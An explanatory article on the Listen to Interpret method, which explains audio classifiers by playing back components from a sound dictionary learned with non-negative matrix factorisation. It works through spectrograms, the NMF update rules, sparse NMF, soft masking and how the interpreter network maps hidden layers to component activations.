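# Explaining audio classifiers with sound dictionaries learned by non-negative matrix factorisation

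## Audio classifiers, spectrograms and explanations one can hear

An audio classifier is a computer program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a recording one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "siren", "dog" or "piano". Nobody can tell from a large network's weights which part of a recording led to which label, so researchers have looked for other ways to find out. One method, Listen to Interpret (L2I), gives its explanations as sound. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which breaks recordings down into a small set of recurring sound patterns, and plays back the patterns that contributed most to the label.

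Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, motivate the method with the example of a house monitor that reports an alarm while a dog is barking, a baby is crying and there is the usual background noise. The report may be correct even if the sound of the alarm didn't cause it. If the alarms in the training recordings mostly came with barking, a bark might be enough to make the monitor report an alarm. Playing the owner the alarm on its own, separated from the other sounds, would explain the report only if the classifier relied on that sound.

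### From air pressure to a table of numbers

A microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second, and the list of these measurements is the waveform. The L2I experiments use 44,100 measurements a second, so five seconds of sound produce 220,500 numbers. When an alarm, a dog and a baby are heard at the same time, each number is the sum of their contributions, which can't be separated from that number alone.

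Frequency helps. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and measures how much of each frequency every frame contains. Di Giorgi, Levy and Sharp (2022), in *Mel Spectrogram Inversion with Stable Pitch*, write it as

$$X[m,n] = \sum_{i} x[i+nR]\,w[i]\,e^{-j\omega_m i}$$

where $x$ is the waveform, $n$ the number of the frame, $R$ the step from one frame to the next, $w$ a window that picks out the frame, and $\omega_m$ the $m$-th frequency. Each $X[m,n]$ is a complex number, which amounts to two ordinary ones. The magnitude gives the strength of that frequency in that frame. The phase gives the point in its cycle at which the wave stands. Set out in a table, with a row for each frequency and a column for each frame, the magnitudes form a spectrogram. The L2I frames last about 23 milliseconds and a new one starts every 11.5, so a five-second clip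 fills 513 rows, about 43 hertz apart, and some 430 columns. A held note appears in such a table as a stack of horizontal lines, and a drum stroke as a vertical one.

Phase is hard to read in a plot, but it affects how a recording sounds. In a steady tone, the phase advances by the same amount from frame to frame, and the pitch wobbles if a reconstruction gets this advance wrong. Errors in the phase relations between frequencies smear the attack of a drum. Turning an edited spectrogram back into sound therefore requires suitable phases. Parekh and colleagues reuse those of the original recording, which they list among the method's limitations.

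Many classifiers take as input a log-mel spectrogram, which is coarser than the ordinary spectrogram. The mel scale follows human hearing, with steps that are about even up to 1,000 hertz and grow wider above that. A mel spectrogram pools the rows of the ordinary spectrogram into bands on this scale, and taking logarithms compresses the range between loud and soft. The L2I classifier uses 128 bands.

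Pooling into mel bands cannot be reversed exactly. *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency of Full-band Magnitude* (2023) writes the mel-spectrogram as $M = EA$, where $A$ is the full table of magnitudes and $E$ holds the band weights. With the L2I settings, each column gives 128 equations for 513 unknowns, so many different spectra satisfy them. As *A sinusoidal signal reconstruction method for the inversion of the mel-spectrogram* (2022) points out, many frequencies can fall in the same mel band, and the phase is also lost. Programs called vocoders use a learned model to estimate the missing information, and the results can be very good for speech. But Di Giorgi and colleagues found that some vocoders designed for speech make sustained musical notes sound unstable.

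This is a problem for explanations, because an alarm rebuilt from mel bands would contain sound that the vocoder added. L2I avoids this by giving the classifier the log-mel spectrogram and basing the explanation on the full spectrogram, which converts directly back to sound. This creates a small mismatch, because the playback contains fine detail that the classifier never received.

### What the network computes

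A convolutional network processes the log-mel table much as it would a photograph. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the table. Each filter produces a new table, called a feature map, with high values wherever a particular pattern occurs, such as the onset of a sound or a tone that holds its pitch. The next layer does the same to the feature maps, and pooling steps in between shrink them, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers, and the classifier in the L2I experiments has six blocks of them. Parekh and colleagues took a network already trained on AudioSet, a very large collection of labelled sound clips, and adapted it to each of their tasks. Its feature maps still run along time and frequency, so activity deep in the network can be matched to an approximate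 moment in the recording.

At the end the network gives each class a score, and a last step turns the scores into numbers between 0 and 1, the class probabilities. How it does so depends on the task. In a single-label task every recording belongs to exactly one class, and Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, use the softmax function, which makes the probabilities add up to one:

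$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

In a multi-label task several classes may be present at once, and each score $s_c$ passes separately through the sigmoid function, $p_c = 1/(1+e^{-s_c})$.

The choice between softmax and the sigmoid affects how a class probability can be interpreted. In an invented example, a classifier gives a clip scores of 3 for alarm, 2 for dog and 1 for baby. Softmax turns these into 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the sigmoid turns them into 95, 88 and 73 per cent. If removing the barking lowers the dog's score to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, the alarm's probability rises to 84 per cent under softmax, because the probabilities must sum to 1, but stays at 95 per cent under the sigmoid. So when an experiment deletes a sound and records the output, a change in a class's probability does not always mean that the evidence for that class has changed.

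### Why a highlighted spectrogram is hard to read

The most common way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, which gives each point of the input a value for how much it contributed to the decision and shows these values as colours on top of the picture. The technique carries over easily to spectrograms. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) does this with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it passed forward, until the whole score is spread over the cells of the spectrogram.

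Becker and colleagues used 30,000 recordings of spoken digits from 60 speakers. In the maps for a network that told male from female voices, most of the relevance lay in the low frequencies, and they suspected that the network was relying on the fundamental frequency of the voice and the harmonics just above it. To test this, they stretched or squeezed the frequency axis until men's recordings had roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to 20, far below chance, so the network now mostly named the opposite sex. For digit recognition, the maps for "zero" and "one" highlighted different regions, but they found it difficult to connect these regions with phonemes, the units of speech sound.

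So a saliency map can serve a specialist who already has an acoustic hypothesis. Most people have none, and they are not good at reading spectrograms either. In a user study in *AudioViewer* (2020), people matching pictures of speech sounds were right 65.5 per cent of the time with mel spectrograms, against 84.5 to 87.9 per cent with images of faces that a network had generated from the same kind of sound. The study tested how well people could tell sounds apart, not how well they understood explanations of classifiers, but it gives some idea of how hard spectrograms are to read. The owner of the house would see a bright patch at three kilohertz and could not tell whether it was the alarm or the upper part of the baby's cry.

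One way to make a saliency map audible is to keep the highlighted cells of the spectrogram, silence the others and play the result. Parekh and colleagues tried this with a recent saliency method on recordings that they had mixed with loud white noise, including one of a rooster. The map was correctly brightest at the rooster's frequencies, but the audio was still full of noise. They attribute this to the smoothness of the map, which comes from enlarging a coarse hidden layer, and to the loss of information in the mel bands. They tried only a few examples with a single method, so the results do not rule out the approach. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) has since trained a network to produce a mask for the full-resolution spectrogram, with results that people can listen to. Even so, *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) repeats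 the observation that many existing approaches to explaining audio models still rely on pictures and figures.

### What a listenable explanation has to get right

A post-hoc method adds an explanation to a trained classifier, which stays frozen, while a by-design method builds the classifier so that its decision passes through the explanation. L2I began as a post-hoc method in 2022 and gained a by-design version in 2023. In the post-hoc version, a second network, the interpreter, takes the activations of the classifier's hidden layers as input and learns to imitate the classifier's output.

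If the interpreter plays the owner a clean alarm, the owner will probably find it convincing, but this establishes only plausibility, meaning that the explanation sounds right to a person. A program with no access to the classifier could have extracted the same alarm from the recording. Fidelity is the rate at which the interpreter's output agrees with the classifier's. It is easy to measure, but the interpreter could output "alarm" on exactly the same recordings as the classifier while relying on different sounds. Faithfulness means that the sound given as the explanation is the one the classifier relied on. The owner wanted to know this, and it is the hardest of these properties to establish because the true cause of a decision is rarely documented. Parekh and colleagues state that an understandable explanation need not be faithful and that the two properties need separate tests.

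To play one sound from a mixture, a method must first separate the mixture into parts. Engineers call this source separation and have long practised it for its own sake. In supervised separation, the developer decides beforehand which types of source to expect, such as voice, drums and bass, and builds the system to extract them. AudioLIME, an earlier explanation method, splits a piece of music into such sources and tests how the classifier responds when some of them are missing. The sources are easy to recognise, but Parekh and colleagues object that the method needs known and meaningful sources to begin with, and there is no such list for recordings made in a house or on a street corner. Unsupervised separation needs no list because it finds patterns that recur in the data. NMF in its basic form is unsupervised, so it works on any recording, but the pieces it produces are unlabelled and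 each may not match a single source, such as an alarm.

Explanation also has a different goal from separation. A separation system succeeds when it recovers the whole alarm cleanly. A classifier may need much less, perhaps two beeps or a narrow band of frequencies, and Parekh and colleagues argue that an explanation should bring out this part and need not recover the whole object. Their argument is sound, but it makes explanations harder to evaluate. Audio quality is a poor guide, because a thin, clipped fragment may be a better explanation than a perfect alarm. Separation research usually compares the output with the clean original, but explanations can't be tested this way because nobody knows in advance which fragment the classifier used.

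### Three collections of recordings

Most of the experiments with L2I use three public datasets. One is Piczak's *ESC-50*, which has 2,000 five-second clips, 40 in each of 50 classes, including clock alarms, sirens, dogs and crying babies. Each clip has one label. Human listeners classify 81.3 per cent of the clips correctly. The L2I classifier reached 82.5 per cent, and the best models on Piczak's list now exceed 98 per cent. Piczak also warns that some of the source recordings had already been processed in ways that may differ by class, mostly by cutting their frequency range. A network could learn to recognise an alarm by this cut, which listeners would not consider part of the alarm's sound.

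SONYC-UST is a dataset of recordings from microphones on the streets of New York. *SONYC-UST-V2* (Cartwright, Cramer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with 18,510 ten-second recordings, each with any number of labels from eight coarse classes. One class, "alert signals", covers reversing beepers, car alarms, car horns and sirens. The sources are often faint and far away, and the volunteers who labelled them agreed only weakly, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

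Another multi-label collection, *OpenMIC-2018* (Humphrey, Durand and McFee, 2018), covers music. It contains 20,000 ten-second excerpts from the Free Music Archive. Paid annotators judged whether particular instruments, from a list of 20, were present in each excerpt. They judged only about a tenth of the possible pairs of excerpt and instrument, so most pairs have no label.

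## How non-negative matrix factorisation learns a dictionary of sounds

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a spectrogram by the product of two smaller tables:

$$X \approx WH$$

Here $X$ is the spectrogram, with $F$ rows for the frequencies and $T$ columns for the frames. The dictionary $W$ has $F$ rows and $K$ columns, and each column is a spectrum that gives the strength of every frequency in a recurring sound. The time activations $H$ have $K$ rows and $T$ columns, and each row gives the strength of one of these spectra in each frame. A column of $W$ and its row of $H$ make up one component. No entry in $X$, $W$ or $H$ is negative.

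Each frame of the recording is then roughly a weighted sum of the spectra in the dictionary. Suppose one column holds the spectrum of the alarm and another the spectrum of a bark. While only the alarm sounds, the alarm's row of $H$ has high values and the bark's row is near zero. When the dog barks too, both rows have high values.

The spectrogram of a five-second clip in the L2I experiments has about 220,000 cells. A dictionary of 100 spectra has 51,300 entries and the activations for the clip have another 43,000, so their product can't just copy the recording. It can come close only if the same few spectra recur in the clip.

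The order of the frames does not affect the dictionary. If the columns of $X$ were shuffled, the same $W$ would fit equally well, with the columns of $H$ shuffled to match. An alarm's rhythm therefore appears in its activations rather than its spectrum, so two alarms with the same pitch but different rhythms can share one component.

### Why adding without subtracting favours parts

Principal components analysis, the best-known of the other methods that write a table as a product of two smaller ones, allows negative numbers. It might describe the recordings from the house by an average spectrum and a pattern that is positive at the alarm's frequencies and negative at the dog's. Adding the pattern to the average gives something like an alarm, and subtracting it gives something like a bark. This description can be compact, but the pattern doesn't correspond to any sound in the house, and a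 sound can't be played at a negative strength.

NMF can only add components together, not subtract them. If a component contains some barking along with the alarm, it adds barking to every frame where it is used for the alarm, and no other component can remove it. The fit improves when each component contains only frequencies that sound together, so the components tend towards separate sounds. Peharz, Stark and Pernkopf point out in *Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using ℓ0-Constraints* that nothing guarantees this. It fails, for example, if the dog barks at every alarm in the collection, always at the same relative loudness, because one component for both sounds then fits as well as two.

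Lee and Seung popularised the idea by showing in 1999 that NMF could learn parts of objects. They applied it to 2,429 small photographs of faces and obtained 49 images, many of which looked like noses, mouths and other parts of a face. Principal components analysis of the same photographs gave distorted whole faces. Two years later, their *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* presented two simple procedures for computing the factors, and much later work relies on these procedures.

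In *Itakura-Saito nonnegative matrix factorization*, Févotte credits Smaragdis and Brown with applying NMF to music spectrograms in 2003 to separate sources and transcribe notes. The model suits the piano well because a key produces much the same spectrum each time it is struck. A column of $W$ can therefore stand for a note, and its row of $H$ shows when the note sounds. Audio engineers have since also used NMF to remove noise and fill gaps in recordings.

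### Computing the two tables

A program that looks for $W$ and $H$ needs a measure of how badly their product fits. The simplest is the squared error, summed over all cells of the spectrogram:

$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \sum_{f,t} \big( X_{ft} - (WH)_{ft} \big)^2$$

Lee and Seung reduce this error with two rules, which the program applies in turn, many times over:

$$H \leftarrow H \odot \frac{W^\top X}{W^\top W H} \qquad\qquad W \leftarrow W \odot \frac{X H^\top}{W H H^\top}$$

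The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division is also entry by entry. In the rule for $H$, the numerator $W^\top X$ measures how well each spectrum matches the recording, and the denominator measures how well it matches the current approximation. If a spectrum matches the recording better than it matches the approximation, the approximation contains too little of it, so the fraction is above 1 and the activation grows. If the approximation contains too much of it, the activation shrinks. When the fit is perfect, every fraction equals 1 and $W$ and $H$ stop changing.

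Multiplying non-negative numbers never gives a negative one, so the program doesn't have to enforce non-negativity separately. But an entry that reaches exactly zero stays zero, which is why the starting values have to be positive.

The rules are a form of gradient descent, the standard method of reducing an error by moving each number in the direction that lowers it. For the activations, gradient descent adds $\eta \odot (W^\top X - W^\top WH)$ to $H$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Setting $\eta = H / (W^\top WH)$ cancels the old $H$ and leaves the multiplicative rule. Lee and Seung prove that the error never rises, even though these steps are not small and large steps can overshoot. They construct a simpler, bowl-shaped function that equals the error at the current activations and is nowhere below it. The update moves the activations to this function's minimum. The error there is no greater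 than the function's value, which is no greater than the error before the update.

The error is convex in $H$ when $W$ is fixed, so it has no local minima above the global minimum where the updates could get stuck. It is also convex in $W$ when $H$ is fixed, but it is not convex in both together. Different starting values can therefore lead to different dictionaries, and more than one may fit equally well.

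### One frame worked by hand

In a made-up example with three frequencies, the dictionary is fixed and has two spectra, $a = (1,1,0)$ for the alarm and $b = (0,1,1)$ for the bark. The frame is $x = (2,3,1) = 2a + b$, so the correct activations are $(2,1)$. The middle frequency is difficult because both sounds are present there and the recording contains only their total.

The program starts from the activations $(1,1)$. These give the approximation $(1,2,1)$, with a squared error of 2. To match $a$ with the frame, the program adds up the frame's values at the frequencies of $a$, which gives $2+3=5$. The match of $b$ is $3+1=4$. The same sums for the approximation are $1+2=3$ and $2+1=3$. The update is therefore

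$$(1,\,1) \;\rightarrow\; \left(1 \cdot \tfrac{5}{3},\; 1 \cdot \tfrac{4}{3}\right) = (1.67,\; 1.33)$$

The approximation is now $(1.67, 3, 1.33)$ and the error has dropped to 0.22. In the next round the matches with the approximation are 4.67 and 4.33, and the activations become

$$\left(1.67 \cdot \tfrac{5}{4.67},\; 1.33 \cdot \tfrac{4}{4.33}\right) = (1.79,\; 1.23)$$

with an error of 0.10. Progress is steady but slow. Each later round removes roughly 30 per cent of the remaining distance, and after ten rounds the activations are $(1.99, 1.01)$. The outer frequencies decide the outcome, because each of them belongs to only one of the spectra. If the alarm and the bark had the same spectrum, no number of rounds could tell them apart.

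### Loud and quiet sounds

Squared error favours loud sounds. Missing a strong frequency by a fifth costs far more than missing a faint one by a fifth, so a dictionary learned this way mostly serves whatever is loudest. Two other measures reduce this imbalance or remove it. For a cell with the value $x$ and the approximation $y$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Lee and Seung also treat, and the Itakura-Saito divergence, whose use in NMF Févotte traces to a 2009 paper that he wrote with Bertin and Durrieu, are

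$$d_{KL}(x|y) = x \log\frac{x}{y} - x + y \qquad\qquad d_{IS}(x|y) = \frac{x}{y} - \log\frac{x}{y} - 1$$

Both are zero when $y = x$. The Itakura-Saito divergence depends only on the ratio of $x$ to $y$, so loudness has no effect on it. The table gives the penalty for the same relative error in a loud cell and in a cell a hundred times weaker.

| Measure | Loud cell: 10, approximated by 8 | Quiet cell: 0.1, approximated by 0.08 | Loud cost divided by quiet cost |
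|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4 | 0.0004 | 10,000 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.23 | 0.0023 | 100 |
| Itakura-Saito | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1 |

All three belong to one family, the β-divergences, with β equal to 2, 1 and 0. Le Roux, Weninger and Hershey (2015), in *Sparse NMF*, give a single update for the whole family. Writing $\Lambda$ for the current approximation $WH$, it is

$$H \leftarrow H \odot \frac{W^\top (X \odot \Lambda^{\beta-2})}{W^\top \Lambda^{\beta-1}}$$

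With β = 2, this is the rule from the hand-worked example. With the other values, the program makes the same comparison between recording and approximation but multiplies each cell by a weight of $1/\Lambda$ for Kullback-Leibler and $1/\Lambda^2$ for Itakura-Saito, so weaker cells count more.

Whether that helps depends on the recording. If a faint alarm sounds behind loud traffic, squared error may leave the alarm without a component of its own. Itakura-Saito gives the alarm as much weight as the traffic, but it gives the faint hiss of the microphone the same weight. L2I uses squared error, but first replaces each magnitude $m$ in the spectrogram with $\log(1+m)$. This replacement would reduce the factor of 10,000 in the table to about 120.

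### Sparse NMF

A dictionary for varied recordings needs many components, but having many can make the factorisation trivial. For example, a dictionary with 513 columns, one for each frequency, reproduces any L2I spectrogram perfectly because $H$ can be a copy of $X$, yet its columns don't describe the sound of an alarm or a dog. Le Roux and colleagues point out more generally that, without a further restriction, a dictionary with about as many columns as there are frequencies leads to meaningless results.

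Sparse NMF adds a cost for every activation:

$$\min_{W,H \ge 0} \; D(X\,|\,WH) + \mu \lVert H \rVert_1 \quad \text{with } \lVert w_k \rVert = 1 \text{ for every } k$$

$D$ is any of the measures above, and $\lVert H \rVert_1$ is the sum of all activations. The weight $\mu$ sets the penalty for using a component. This penalty tends to favour explaining a frame with two components over twenty weak ones, so it favours a spectrum that fits a whole alarm over a collection of single frequencies.

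The penalty adds $\mu$ to the denominator of the update for $H$. In the hand-worked example, the activations settle at $(1.5, 0.5)$ instead of $(2,1)$ when $\mu = 1.5$, and at $(1,0)$ when $\mu = 3$, so the bark disappears from the description even though it was in the frame. A heavy penalty gives a simpler description but loses weak sounds and understates strong ones.

The condition $\lVert w_k \rVert = 1$ fixes the length of every spectrum (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Without it the penalty would have no effect, because a program could bring the penalty close to zero without switching off any component. It could do this by repeatedly multiplying $W$ by ten and dividing $H$ by ten, which cuts the penalty to a tenth each time but leaves the product unchanged.

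A common shortcut for enforcing the condition is to run the ordinary updates and then rescale each spectrum to length 1. To keep the product the same, the program must also rescale the activations the other way, which can raise the penalty again. When Le Roux and colleagues used this shortcut to train 1,000 components on speech, the value of the objective began to rise after a few rounds. When they instead wrote the rescaled spectra into the objective and derived the updates from that, its value fell throughout.

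They compared both versions with a method that uses randomly chosen frames of the training recordings as the dictionary instead of learning one. Many researchers believed that this method worked as well as sparse NMF or better. On a standard test of separating speech from noise, the correct form of sparse NMF gave clearly cleaner speech than the other version or the random frames. L2I learns its dictionaries with sparse NMF and cites this work, although a dictionary that separates speech well may not be the best one for explaining a classifier.

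### Turning one component back into sound

Multiplying a column of $W$ by its row of $H$ gives a full-sized table with only that component in it. Playing this table directly would sound crude, because the component has the same spectrum in every frame and only its loudness varies. Engineers use it to divide up the original recording instead. For each cell they work out the component's share of the total approximation, and they give the component that share of what the microphone actually picked up:

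$$X_k = \frac{w_k h_k^\top}{WH} \odot X$$

The fraction is called the soft mask because its values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, while a hard mask would assign each cell entirely to one component. In the hand-worked example, the alarm contributes $(2,2,0)$ to a total of $(2,3,1)$, so its mask is $(1, \tfrac{2}{3}, 0)$, and applying the mask to the frame gives $(2,2,0)$. After only two rounds of updates, with activations of $(1.79, 1.23)$, the mask would have been $(1, 0.59, 0)$ and the alarm would have received $(2, 1.78, 0)$. The error in the outer frequencies is gone because their strength now comes from the recording and not from the approximation.

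Each component's table still needs the phases of the original recording. If a cell has a magnitude of 3 and the wave is 40 degrees into its cycle, the alarm gets a magnitude of 2 and the bark a magnitude of 1, both at 40 degrees. The inverse short-time Fourier transform then turns each table into a waveform. The phase is right where only the alarm sounds, but where the two sounds overlap, it is the phase of the mixture, which generally belongs to neither.

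L2I follows this procedure, except that the activations come from the interpreter instead of the updates above, and the mask divides the logarithmic values. The model requires values that add up across sounds, which logarithmic values don't.

The shares in every cell add up to 1, so soft masking divides the whole recording among the components, including sounds that match no spectrum in the dictionary. If a door slams during the alarm and no component resembles a slam, the mask splits the sound among the components active at the slam's frequencies, and part of it may be heard in the playback of the alarm.

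### The dictionaries used in Listen to Interpret

Parekh and colleagues learn each dictionary once, before training the interpreter, and then keep it fixed. They build the dictionary differently for each collection of recordings.

ESC-50 is divided into five parts, or folds, of 400 clips. Each experiment leaves out one fold for testing, and the dictionary is learned from the other 1,600 clips. Parekh and colleagues joined the spectrograms of these clips end to end and factorised them together into 100 components, after averaging the frames in groups of five to save memory. The resulting table still has about 138,000 columns. Each covers nearly 60 milliseconds, so a click shorter than this is blended with the sound around it. The factorisation doesn't use the clips' labels, so although there are two components per class on average, none is reserved for a particular class.

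The same procedure did not work well on the New York street recordings of SONYC-UST, because background noise is nearly everywhere in them and many of the components described it. Parekh and colleagues therefore first learned 10 components to represent noise from training clips with no positive label. They then kept these fixed and learned 10 new components from 700 random clips with a positive label for one class, such as alert signals. Since the fixed components already accounted for much of the traffic hum, the new ones could describe what else was in the clips. They did this for each of the eight classes.

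The final dictionary of 80 components consists of the eight sets of 10. It leaves out the noise components, which were used only to help build it. This is a drawback because soft masking has to assign the background noise of a new recording to components in the dictionary, and none were set aside for it. Some of the 80 still resemble noise, as Parekh and colleagues acknowledge, and these can take up part of it. The rest of the noise may end up in the sounds that the method plays as an explanation.

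For each of the 20 instruments in the music dataset OpenMIC-2018, Parekh and colleagues took 500 random clips labelled positive for that instrument and learned 15 components from them, giving 300 in all. They left out the noise step because noise is rare in this dataset.

Only the ESC-50 dictionary is fully unsupervised, although NMF is often described that way. For SONYC-UST and OpenMIC, each group of components comes from clips selected by their labels. Parekh and colleagues describe learning a separate dictionary for each class as the traditional supervised use of NMF. 10 of the 80 components came from clips containing alert signals, which helps L2I play something like a siren when it explains the label "alert signals".

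But a label applies to a whole clip, not to a component. A street recording with a car horn usually also contains engines and voices, and a recording labelled "violin" may contain a piano throughout. Components learned from these clips can describe any of those sounds, so a component from the alert-signal group may not describe an alert signal, and one has to listen to it to find out.

Learning the dictionary took 30 to 40 per cent of the total training time, which was about 50 minutes for one fold of ESC-50 and 150 minutes for SONYC-UST on a single graphics processor.

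### How many components

No formula gives the right number of components, and Parekh and colleagues call the choice a long-standing problem in NMF research. They started from earlier work that had classified acoustic scenes reasonably well with 128 components. They then adjusted the number to the variety of each dataset, so ESC-50, which has 50 classes, got more components than SONYC-UST, which has eight classes. OpenMIC got the most because it is the largest of the three and also quite varied. Finally, they trained interpreters with dictionaries of different sizes and checked how well each reproduced the spectrogram and the classifier's output. The gains levelled off beyond a certain size.

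They measured these gains on test clips, so the choice depended partly on the data used in the later evaluation. The effect is probably small, since neighbouring values on a plateau give similar results. A more serious limitation is that neither measure shows whether the components make sense to a listener. On OpenMIC, the interpreter agreed well with the classifier even with a small dictionary, so agreement gives little guidance on how finely to divide the music.

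With a single component, the soft mask equals 1 in every cell, so the explanation is the entire recording, including the dog and the baby. With a few components, one component probably has to represent both the alarm and another sound that is strong at similar frequencies, such as the baby's cry, and the owner would hear both.

With too many components, the factorisation splits the alarm across several of them. One may hold its low frequencies, another its high frequencies and a third the click at the start of each beep. No single component sounds like an alarm, and a method that plays only the components with the largest contributions may leave some of them out.

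Each component has a fixed spectrum, so some sounds need several components, however large the dictionary is. A two-tone alarm needs two components, one for each tone. A single component could contain both tones, but it wouldn't show which one is sounding. A siren that glides from 600 to 1,200 hertz crosses about 14 rows of the L2I spectrogram, and reproducing it accurately takes a series of components that become active in turn as the pitch rises. The ten components learned from alert signals on SONYC-UST have to cover such sirens and all the other alert signals.

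## How the dictionary is used to explain a classifier's hidden layers

L2I keeps the trained classifier and the learned dictionary $W$ fixed and trains only an interpreter, whose two parts Parekh and colleagues call Ψ and Θ. Ψ converts the activations in the classifier's hidden layers into time activations for the dictionary. Θ converts those time activations into class probabilities, which should match the classifier's own. To explain why the house monitor reported an alarm, L2I finds the components that raised the "alarm" score in Θ and plays the part of the recording they account for.

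### From feature maps to time activations

Ψ takes as input the feature maps from the last three of the classifier's six convolutional blocks. Pooling between blocks makes these maps different sizes, so Ψ first resamples them to a common height and width. The combined maps have three dimensions (time, frequency and the number of maps), whereas a table of time activations has only two.

Ψ is also a convolutional network, but much simpler than the classifier. Its stages shrink the frequency axis and stretch the time axis to $T$ frames, one for each column of the spectrogram. They also change the number of maps to $K$, one for each spectrum in the dictionary. Ψ replaces negative values with zero, so its output is non-negative. For a five-second clip from ESC-50, the output is a table of 100 rows and about 430 columns, the same shape as $H$ in an ordinary factorisation. Parekh and colleagues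 write this output as $H_{\mathcal I}(x)$, where $x$ is the clip.

The two tables have the same shape but are computed from different inputs. Ordinary NMF computes the activations from the recording's spectrogram, without the classifier. Ψ uses only the classifier's hidden activations to predict how strongly each spectrum sounds in each frame. If the classifier had discarded every trace of the baby's cry before block 4, Ψ would have nothing to predict it from.

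This ties the activations only loosely to the classifier. Hidden layers contain much information that has no effect on a particular decision, and training rewards Ψ for recovering it. Ψ can also predict some crying from activity that a bark caused, if the two sounds often occur together in the training clips. So a high value in the cry's row of $H_{\mathcal I}(x)$ is no evidence that the classifier used the cry.

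Ψ also relies on feature maps with time and frequency axes. Parekh and colleagues warn that a different kind of classifier would need a redesigned interpreter.

### Imitating the classifier with one linear layer

Θ first reduces each row of activations to a single number. It does this with attention weights, a list $a$ with one weight for each frame:

$$z = H_{\mathcal I}(x)\,a$$

Averaging over a five-second recording would dilute two short beeps, and taking the maximum would ignore everything except the strongest frame. Parekh and colleagues describe attention as a compromise between the two. They also tried the maximum, which agreed with the classifier more often than attention did on ESC-50 and less often on the other two datasets.

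A single linear layer then computes the score for each class $c$ by multiplying each pooled activation $z_k$ by a weight $\theta_{c,k}$ and adding up the products. Softmax or the sigmoid turns the scores into probabilities, depending on the task. The linear layer for ESC-50 has 5,000 weights (100 components × 50 classes), which are the same for every clip.

A deeper Θ could probably imitate the classifier better, but how it combined the components would itself need explaining. With one linear layer, readers can see how much each component added to the score.

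The linear layer gets only one number per component, which leaves out most of the timing information. It therefore can't have a weight for "beeps at regular intervals". If the classifier recognises alarms by their rhythm, L2I can only play the rhythmic sound, and the listener has to guess that the rhythm mattered.

### What the training rewards

Parekh and colleagues train Ψ and Θ together by minimising a sum of three terms over the training clips:

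$$\mathcal L = \sum_x \Big[ \underbrace{-\sum_c f(x)_c \log \Theta(H_{\mathcal I}(x))_c}_{\text{imitation}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert X - W H_{\mathcal I}(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\lVert H_{\mathcal I}(x)\rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity}} \Big]$$

Here $f(x)_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. The imitation term shown is for single-label tasks, and multi-label tasks use a similar expression with separate terms for the presence and absence of each class. The weights are $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.8$ for ESC-50 and SONYC-UST, and $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for OpenMIC.

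The imitation term compares the interpreter's output with the classifier's and doesn't use the true labels. If the classifier mistakes a crying baby for an alarm, the interpreter should make the same mistake. The term doesn't usually reach zero, even when the interpreter copies the classifier perfectly. If the classifier gives alarm, dog and baby probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, an interpreter with exactly these probabilities has an imitation loss of 0.83, and one that swaps the alarm and dog probabilities has a loss of 1.27.

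With only the imitation term, Ψ and Θ would be a second classifier. Row 12 of the table could hold any quantity that helps to predict the classes, even one unrelated to the twelfth spectrum in the dictionary. Playing that component would then produce a sound unrelated to the reason for its high score.

With the reconstruction term alone, the table computed from the hidden layers would approximate an ordinary factorisation of the clip. It would describe the dog, the baby and the alarm in equal detail, and nothing would connect these sounds to the classifier's decision.

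A table of zeros minimises the sparsity term, so the term is useful only together with reconstruction, where it has the same effect as the penalty in sparse NMF.

Comparison with FLINT, an earlier method developed by three of the same researchers, suggests what the fixed dictionary contributes. FLINT also takes hidden layers as input and imitates the classifier, but it learns its own attributes instead of using known spectra. To interpret an attribute, a program alters a recording step by step until the attribute responds strongly. When Parekh and colleagues tried this on a few noisy recordings from ESC-50, the altered sounds usually kept the noise and weren't recognisable as anything.

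### Which components count

After training, L2I takes the class that the classifier predicted and computes the relevance of every component to it:

$$r_{k,c,x} = \frac{z_k\,\theta_{c,k}}{\max_l |z_l\,\theta_{c,l}|}$$

The numerator is the component's contribution to the interpreter's score for class $c$, and the denominator is the size of the largest contribution in the clip. L2I keeps the components whose relevance exceeds a threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1.

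In an invented example with three components, a clip has the label "alarm":

| Component | Pooled activation | Weight for "alarm" | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Crying | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.17 |
| Hiss | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

A threshold of 0.1 keeps the beep and the hiss, and 0.5 keeps only the beep. The crying is louder than the hiss, but it lowers the alarm score, so no threshold would keep it. L2I therefore never plays sounds that count against a class, although a person might want to know that the crying nearly made the classifier miss an alarm.

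A relevance of 1.0 doesn't mean that the contribution was large, because the relevances would be the same if all three contributions were a tenth of their size. Relevance can also mislead in a single-label task, where softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the beep's weight for "dog" were also 1.5, the beep would add 1.2 to both scores without favouring alarm over dog, but its relevance for "alarm" would still be 1.0.

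The threshold can also discard components that have little relevance individually but a lot in total. If 20 components in a dictionary of 100 each had a relevance of 0.09, their total would exceed the relevance of the strongest component, but a threshold of 0.1 would discard them all. This is most likely to happen with sounds that the dictionary has split across many components, such as gliding sirens.

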